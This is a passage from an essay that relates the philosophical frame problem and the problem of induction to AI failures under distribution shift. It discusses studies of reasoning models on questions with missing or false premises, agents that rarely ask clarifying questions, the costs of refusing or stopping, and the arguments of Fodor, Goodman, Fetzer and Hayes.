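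Fang and his co-authors point out that the theorems depend on conditions that may not hold in practice. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard. The strict standard requires a single number of examples to be enough in every case, while the weaker one lets the number vary from case to case. This is encouraging, but engineers who don't know which case they face may not know whether they have enough examples.

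### Questions with a premise missing

Someone who answers a question assumes that it contains what the answer depends on. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, broke this assumption by removing one number from each of 582 school maths problems. In one, James runs three sprints three times a week, and the model has to say how many metres he runs without knowing the length of a sprint. A good response points out the gap or asks for the number. The table shows how often four models did this, with the average length of their responses in tokens (words or parts of words):

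| | Declined or asked | Length, premise missing | Length, complete question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 202 | 212 |
| o1 | 55.7% | 838 | 348 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1,516 | 384 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.5% | 3,246 | 1,226 |

All the models except GPT-4o are reasoning models. The reasoning models wrote much more when the premise was missing, and the extra text was usually useless. Given only the question "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek R1 generated reasoning for several minutes and answered 2.

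These four models differ in many ways, so the table can't show what reasoning training does. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison between two reasoning models and the ordinary models they were built from. The test has more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer definitely, including ones with missing details, false premises and no known answer. An example is how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the owner hasn't mentioned its weight. The reasoning models declined 24% less often on average. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on ordinary questions but no better at declining, and sometimes worse. Among ordinary models, size made almost no difference.

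A likely cause is that reasoning training rewards correct final answers, and every training problem has one. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, this way. Its score on incomplete problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7, while its accuracy on complete school maths problems rose from 84% to 94%.

To ask a useful question, a model also has to work out what is missing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked a single fact, with a list of questions to choose from. The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time in school maths, but none reached 50% on logic puzzles or on planning problems with blocks. GPT-4o chose the right question for 27% of the logic puzzles, and did no better on those it could solve once it had the missing fact. Seeing what a problem lacks therefore seems to be partly a separate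 skill from solving it. When "not sure" was an option, three of the models chose it for only 0.7% to 4.6% of the planning problems, although it was the right response to 41.8%.

### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an incomplete question may have failed to detect the missing information, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by checking whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the missing information. They tested two reasoning models without changes, with a prompt to check first that nothing was missing, and after training to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable and stop if it wasn't.

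| | Recognised the gap | Declined to answer | Correct on complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (14B) | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% |
| – with prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% |
| – after training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| – with prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
| – after training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

Both models originally answered more than half of the questions in which they had recognised gaps. For Qwen3, the prompt alone produced most of the effect that training did.

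Models behave similarly when a prompt contains a false premise. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that says quenching is the same as tempering and then asks how enthalpy applies to metalworking. A model can identify the first statement as an error but often just explains enthalpy. Training may help less with false premises. In *TIAR* (2026), a study of abstention training, models declined nearly all questions with no known answer but fewer than half of those with a false premise.

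People are better than reasoning models at noticing that a question can't be answered, though not perfect. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 83 people who judged whether questions were answerable. They recognised unanswerable questions more often than chance, and took no longer over them than over answerable ones. Every reasoning model tested did worse. The comparison favours the people somewhat, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and chose between two buttons, while the models wrote free responses. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

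### Is declining the right response?

*RealFin* (2026) removes conditions from finance questions and finds that models fill the gaps with default assumptions. Filling a gap silently is sometimes the right thing to do in conversation. McCarthy's customer didn't have to say that the bird could fly, and someone who asks about interest on savings may not want to discuss how often the bank adds it. But James's sprints have no normal length, so any answer is a guess.

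Tong and colleagues allow for this by scoring responses during training. A model gets 1 point for asking about the missing quantity, 0.6 for an answer that treats it as a variable, and 0.3 for declining. It loses 0.3 for stating an assumption and giving a definite answer, and 1 for silently making up the fact. This training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 51.7, but training it simply to say "I don't know" had already produced 48.7. The extra benefit is small, especially since the scoring used the same categories as the training.

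All this training depends on someone knowing which questions are incomplete. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) observes that several such methods use tasks where a premise is objectively missing or an answer is verifiable. The researchers usually know a premise is missing because they removed it themselves. The qualification problem involves exceptions that nobody has thought of, and how far the training carries over to them is an open question.

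The latest agents still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests computer-using agents on tasks where users leave some of their requirements unstated. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of these omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions across the whole benchmark. Only 24% of these were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

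Asking the user about missing details can greatly improve a system's performance. In *LHAW* (2026), which removes details from long tasks, being able to ask the user raised GPT-5.2's success rate on a set of programming tasks by 22 percentage points to 91%. Asking did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stayed at 79% on the same tasks.

### The cost of stopping

An optimist can reply that a system only needs to detect that events aren't going as expected, and stop, without identifying which assumption has failed. A few expectations about results can then cover many causes that nobody listed. The fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of the house without knowing about the basement. Similarly, the Cruise car eventually stopped because of a mismatch between its wheels, without identifying the woman underneath it.

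This seems right, and it makes the impossibility of a complete list much less serious. But a system can detect a failed assumption only through something it measures, and it may detect the failure too late, as she did.

Stopping for a false alarm also does harm. In the base-rate example there are about 53 false alarms for each real one, so stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a real failure does more than 53 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. That may be true of a program that can wait a minute before deleting files, but it is doubtful for a car on a motorway.

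Refusing to answer involves the same trade-off. After training, Gu and colleagues' DeepSeek model also refused 7.6% of the complete questions. If one question in ten lacks a premise, 56% of the model's refusals are justified, but if one in 1,000 does, only about 1% are. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) found a similar problem in agents that search for information. Rewarding the agents for refusing made their remaining answers more reliable, but they answered far fewer questions correctly.

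Asking is less disruptive than stopping if the system has other work to do while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who supervises several agents and is only sometimes available. An agent that has asked a question can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer itself. For example, an agent comparing suppliers' prices can calculate delivery costs while it waits to hear about the budget. A driverless car at a dark intersection has no other work to do, and it blocks the road while it waits for an answer.

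## Does the frame problem explain failure under distribution shift?

The frame problem explains only some of the failures that people blame on distribution shift. It explains cases where a system ignores a fact it could have used (the relevance problem) or where its designers left out an exception to a sound rule (the qualification problem). It doesn't explain the most typical failures, in which a model learns a correlation that later changes, because the model's training already explains them. Some philosophers see a deeper link in induction, the inference from past cases to future ones. That link seems real, but it is too general to explain why one model fails and another doesn't.

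### The case for yes

Wheeler defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a machine can act appropriately given what is relevant in its context. A classifier that calls a cow a camel because the cow is standing on sand fails to do this, and so does Dennett's first robot, which pulls out the wagon with the bomb on it. Both carry on as usual because they don't detect that an unstated condition matters.

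Wheeler also gives a reason to expect distribution shift to expose the frame problem. He reports that critics of AI commonly think researchers have mostly side-stepped the problem by working in restricted worlds that change little and contain few contexts. The designer of such a world can define in advance every context and everything that could be relevant. The critics meant this to apply to both logic-based programs and neural networks. For a trained model, the assumption that future data will come from the same source as past data seems to serve the same purpose. While that assumption holds, a model that is not sensitive to relevance can appear to be, and a shift reveals that it is not.

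This argument requires that the frame problem can arise for neural networks. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) argued that it can, and concluded that it was "no less serious" for networks than for classical programs. They examined an approach that uses "intrinsic" representations, whose own structure replaces explicit rules. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, moving the toy cup also moves the toy spoon inside it, so nobody has to write a rule about spoons. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that networks could handle large amounts of complexly structured information, even though networks might seem well suited to intrinsic representations because they spread each piece of information across many units.

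Their doubt about scale looks much weaker now that language models handle far more structured information than any network could in 1998. Some of it remains reasonable, because models in 2026 still often miss the secondary effects of a command, even when they are given the code.

Samuels supports the view that the frame problem explains failure under distribution shift, although his aim is to defend classical programs. In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, he responds to critics who think that relevance problems refute those programs. He replies that some of these problems are hard research questions for any satisfactory account of cognition. If so, neural networks face them too. But he also argues that other relevance problems arise only if one greatly overestimates what people can do, so it may be misleading to ask whether "the" problem arises for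 networks.

In *Framing the predictive mind*, Reynolds (2024) applies Dreyfus's criticism to predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. Trained models also learn by reducing prediction errors, so this kind of learning may not be enough to avoid the frame problem.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) calls the limits of current neural models the "prediction frame problem". It describes these models as restricted to their training data and to well-defined, static environments, and as unable to keep learning new symbols as they come into use. This makes failure under distribution shift a modern form of the frame problem almost by definition. The description seems too strong for language models, which can use an invented word correctly once the prompt explains it.

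### The case for no

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy poses the philosophical problem only for robots that store explicit, sentence-like representations. The question is then how a set of such sentences could capture what is relevant. An image classifier has no sentences to search or revise. It applies the same calculation to every picture, so the problem of choosing which beliefs to reconsider and when to stop doesn't arise.

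According to Gryz, Dreyfus regarded the frame problem as a pseudo-problem that a misguided research programme had created. Horgan and Tienson suggest how a different design might escape it. They describe a brain or a network as a dynamical system, whose whole state at one moment shapes its state at the next. Such a system might respond to what is relevant without a separate step for retrieving the right sentences. Their proposal is a framework rather than a working solution, but it gives some reason to think that the problem depends on the system's design.

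The best argument that the frame problem does not explain failure under distribution shift is that such failures already have a complete explanation. Training reduces a model's average loss on a sample, and relying on a correlation in the sample is one way to reduce it. If the correlation later changes, the model's predictions get worse by an amount that can be calculated from the old and new frequencies. Saying that the model also failed to recognise that the background was irrelevant adds nothing to this explanation.

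This argument is convincing for simple classifiers but less so for language models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against the Redescription Fallacy, the mistake of inferring that a network lacks an ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. A person's brain consists of cells exchanging chemical and electrical signals, but the person can still overlook a fact they know. Similarly, a language model may have learned only statistical patterns and still fail to use something it knows. Determining whether this has happened requires evidence about what the model learned and how it works internally.

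### Four kinds of failure

Someone who answers "in part" can ask, for each failure, what happened to the condition that mattered. There are at least four possibilities:

- The information was never available. Waymo's cars, for example, had no information about how far the San Francisco power cut extended.
- The information was available, but the system didn't use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash, although it nearly always corrected itself when Jo asked how the car would get washed.
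- A sound rule met a false precondition. MYCIN recommended a drug that kills cholera bacteria, but the patient would have died before the end of the treatment.
- A learned correlation changed. In the coloured-digits experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, colour usually matched the label in training but seldom did in the test, and an ordinary model got most of the test digits wrong.

Real accidents can combine several of these. Pulling over is often a sound response to a side collision, but Cruise's rule relied on the false assumption that nobody was under the car. A camera also showed the pedestrian's legs the whole time, so the software failed to use some information that was available.

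The table shows how far the relevance and qualification problems cover each kind of failure:

| | Relevance problem | Qualification problem |
|---|---|---|
| Information never available | Only if the system should have looked for it | Partly, since nobody can list everything a system will need to know |
| Information available but not used | Yes | No |
| Sound rule, false precondition | Only if the system had the relevant fact | Yes |
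| Learned correlation changed | No | Only if we stretch the idea |

The last entry is the most debatable, because one could read "red digits are low numbers" as a rule with an unstated condition, that the digits come from a source like the training data. The qualification problem would then cover every failure under distribution shift. But McCarthy was concerned with rules that normally hold and have open-ended exceptions. Tetracycline still kills cholera bacteria when the patient is about to die, so a programmer can keep MYCIN's rule and add an exception. The link between colour and number was wrong 90% of the time in the test, too often to treat the failures as exceptions, so the model needed a different rule.

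The logical frame problem doesn't appear in the table because none of these failures resulted from a shortage of frame axioms.

### What happens when someone changes the conditions

The three answers imply different things about what should help. If the system failed because it didn't register a condition, telling it the missing fact should let it succeed. If it is only following a correlation, the fact should make little difference, unless training also taught it to respond to facts of that kind. On the "in part" view, the result depends on the kind of failure.

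In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout did much better when the question stated the constraint, but not when it contained some other extra clause. We would expect this if the model had the knowledge but didn't use it unless prompted. Critics of a link to the frame problem can reply that the model learned to use stated conditions from training text, which probably often contains conditions followed by answers that respect them. This still leaves unexplained why the model failed to use the same knowledge unprompted.

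The model in the coloured-digits experiment takes only an image as input, so nobody can tell it that the colours are misleading. Engineers who know this can remove the colours and retrain the model. Telling a system the missing fact therefore can't help with this kind of failure in the way it helps with the other, as the "in part" view predicts.

If the failure comes from a correlation, adding more varied data should help wherever the new data weaken that correlation. Someone who blames the qualification problem would also expect varied data to help, but only with the conditions that vary. The results for CLIP fit both predictions. Its varied training images seem to have made it more robust, but much of its success with drawings and other artistic images depended on having seen similar ones.

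A more revealing experiment would give more training data to a model that fails to use facts it has already learned. If Sonnet 4.5 has learned that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, training it on a thousand more descriptions of car washes should help little. Examples of people deciding whether to walk or drive might help more, because the model could learn from them when to use that fact.

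The third change is to remove the constraint, for instance by changing the errand from washing a car to buying a gift card. A model that only overlooks constraints should then do well, because there is none to overlook, but one that has learned to associate a type of question with an answer may give the same answer as before. In the tests by Li and colleagues, models answered as if a removed constraint still applied much more often than they missed a real one, so overlooking a condition can't be the whole explanation.

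Supporters of the link might reply that treating an irrelevant condition as relevant is also a failure to judge relevance. That is reasonable, and Dennett's second robot made much the same mistake. But the frame problem would then predict both that error and the failure to consider relevant conditions, so no pattern of errors could be evidence against this explanation.

The car-wash question also suggests that the two explanations are less opposed than they seem. When Li and colleagues varied the distance, seven models' preference for walking changed in much the same way whether the errand was washing a car or getting coffee. These models seem to have learned that short distances go with walking, and this correlation largely outweighed the purpose of the trip. If they also knew what a car wash requires, as Sonnet 4.5 did, their reliance on the correlation explains why they didn't use that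 knowledge.

The "in part" view fits the results best, but it has four categories of failure, so one could make it fit by waiting to see which remedy works and classifying the failure accordingly. To avoid this, researchers would have to classify a failure before trying to fix it. For example, they could ask the model in a separate conversation whether a car must be present to be washed, and predict that a reminder will help only if the model answers correctly. It would count against the view if reminders worked just as well for models that gave the wrong answer.

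### Fridgeons

The deepest proposed link concerns the choice of properties. The usual justification for the law of inertia is that most things don't change when someone acts. Fodor challenged this justification in 1987. Some actions, such as detonating a bomb, change many things. More importantly, how much changes depends on which properties we count.

To show this, Fodor invented the term "fridgeon". Every particle in the universe is a fridgeon while his fridge is running, and none is when it's off. If being a fridgeon counts as a property, the small act of switching the fridge off changes every particle in the universe, and it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were.

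Fridgeons are no trouble for logic. A single successor state axiom covers every particle x:

Fridgeon(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = switch_on ∨ (Fridgeon(x, s) ∧ a ≠ switch_off)

Under the axiom, a particle is a fridgeon after an action if the action switched the fridge on, or if the particle was already a fridgeon and the action didn't switch the fridge off. But the designer can't use the axiom to decide whether to include fridgeons in the first place. A robot that included them would have to treat switching off a fridge as a change to every particle in the universe, and "leave everything else alone" would be useless advice.

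Excluding strange properties and keeping natural ones does not solve Fodor's problem. Gryz points out that location is a natural property, and that the locations of elementary particles change even more often than Fodor switches his fridge on or off. We ignore these changes because they hardly ever matter to what we are doing. Gryz therefore suggests that Fodor's problem may reduce to Dennett's, since choosing the right properties may just mean choosing the relevant ones.

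### Grue

Fodor's argument closely resembles one that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The same evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green", which implies that an emerald first examined in 2051 will be green, and "all emeralds are grue", which implies that it will be blue.

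Everybody prefers "green" to "grue", but it is hard to say why. "Grue" is defined using a date, but Goodman showed that "green" can be too. He added "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before 2050 and bleen otherwise. So induction works only with a suitable choice of properties, just as the law of inertia holds only in a suitable reference frame, and the observations don't determine which properties are suitable.

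The same argument applies to a trained model. For any rule f that fits the training data, there is a rule g that gives the same answer as f for every input from the training source and a different answer for every other input. The two rules make the same errors on the training set and on a test set from the same source, so no amount of data from that source could show that f is better than g. If training produces f rather than g, something other than the data must explain why, such as the design of the network.

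In practice, models seem to fail by learning rules based on ordinary properties, such as colour and grass, rather than rules as strange as g. Excluding everything that resembles "grue" would therefore not remove most shortcuts, just as excluding fridgeons does not remove facts about the particles' locations.

### Fetzer and Hayes

Fetzer took the comparison with induction furthest, arguing in 1991 that the frame problem is an instance of the problem of induction because both are about justifying some inferences about the future rather than others.

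Fetzer (2005), in *Frame Problem*, develops the argument from a remark by Bertrand Russell. It is false that the future will be like the past in every respect, and trivially true that it will be in some respect. The difficulty is to find the respects that justify a prediction. Fetzer thinks laws of nature provide them. If every Ferrari in history happened to be red, "all Ferraris are red" would be true, but it would not be a law, because someone could repaint one. But no process could make gold stop being malleable.

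The Ferraris illustrate how a learned correlation can change. A classifier trained on those cars could learn to depend on their colour, and it would score well until the cars were painted blue.

Fetzer concludes that the frame problem is solvable in principle for closed systems, in which the description includes every factor that affects the outcome. An atom of polonium-218 is one example, because it has an even chance of decaying within about three minutes, whatever the weather or the day of the week. But we can't list every relevant factor for most everyday situations, which is the qualification problem, so Fetzer's solution wouldn't work for cases like McCarthy's rowboat.

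Hayes replied to Fetzer in the same 1991 volume. According to Fetzer's account, Hayes held that the frame problem is about finding suitable ways to express inferences, not about justifying them. Hayes also criticised Fetzer's suggestion that a programmer could use one-way conditionals. Such a program could infer that a match will light if someone strikes it in the right conditions, but it could not infer from a match staying unlit that nobody struck it. Fetzer answered that predictions require only the forward inference. He added that even Hayes accepted that a solution needs a theory of causation.

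Hayes seems right about the logical frame problem. A designer who knew for certain what every action changes would have nothing left to justify, but could still need thousands of frame axioms to write that knowledge down. Reiter's method makes those axioms unnecessary, but gives no reason to believe that paint stays on a box when someone moves it. Since each problem can remain after the other is solved, neither is an instance of the other.

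Fetzer has a better case on Fodor's definition of the frame problem. Sperber and Wilson quote Fodor's description of it as "just the problem of nondemonstrative inference", or reasoning from evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Induction is the standard example of such reasoning, so the frame problem defined this way must overlap with the problem of induction. Fetzer also cites a weaker claim by Selmer Bringsjord and Chris Welty, that the frame problem presupposes a solution to the problem of induction. This is more plausible, because designers have to learn from experience what changes an object's colour before they can write an axiom about it.

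### Does induction explain any particular failure?

The problem of induction applies equally to models that fail and models that succeed. Miller and colleagues tested tumour detectors, some of which were equally accurate at familiar hospitals. At a new hospital, those detectors ranged from as accurate as before to no better than guessing. All of them had generalised from past cases and faced the same shift. The successful detectors also depended on the right choice of properties, so that dependence explains very little about why the others failed.

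To explain why a particular detector failed, researchers have to find out which property it was using and show that this property changed. The new hospital stained and photographed its tissue differently, so they might suspect that the detector relied on stain colour. They could test this by recolouring the old images and checking whether the detector's accuracy fell. Goodman's argument gives them a reason to look for a badly chosen property, but they can't use it to identify which one.

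The comparison with induction does explain, more generally, why data from a single source can't guarantee good performance elsewhere. Rules f and g show that this holds even with unlimited data and a perfect score. Every training method must therefore favour some rules over others for reasons that don't come from the data, and those reasons may be wrong for the next hospital.
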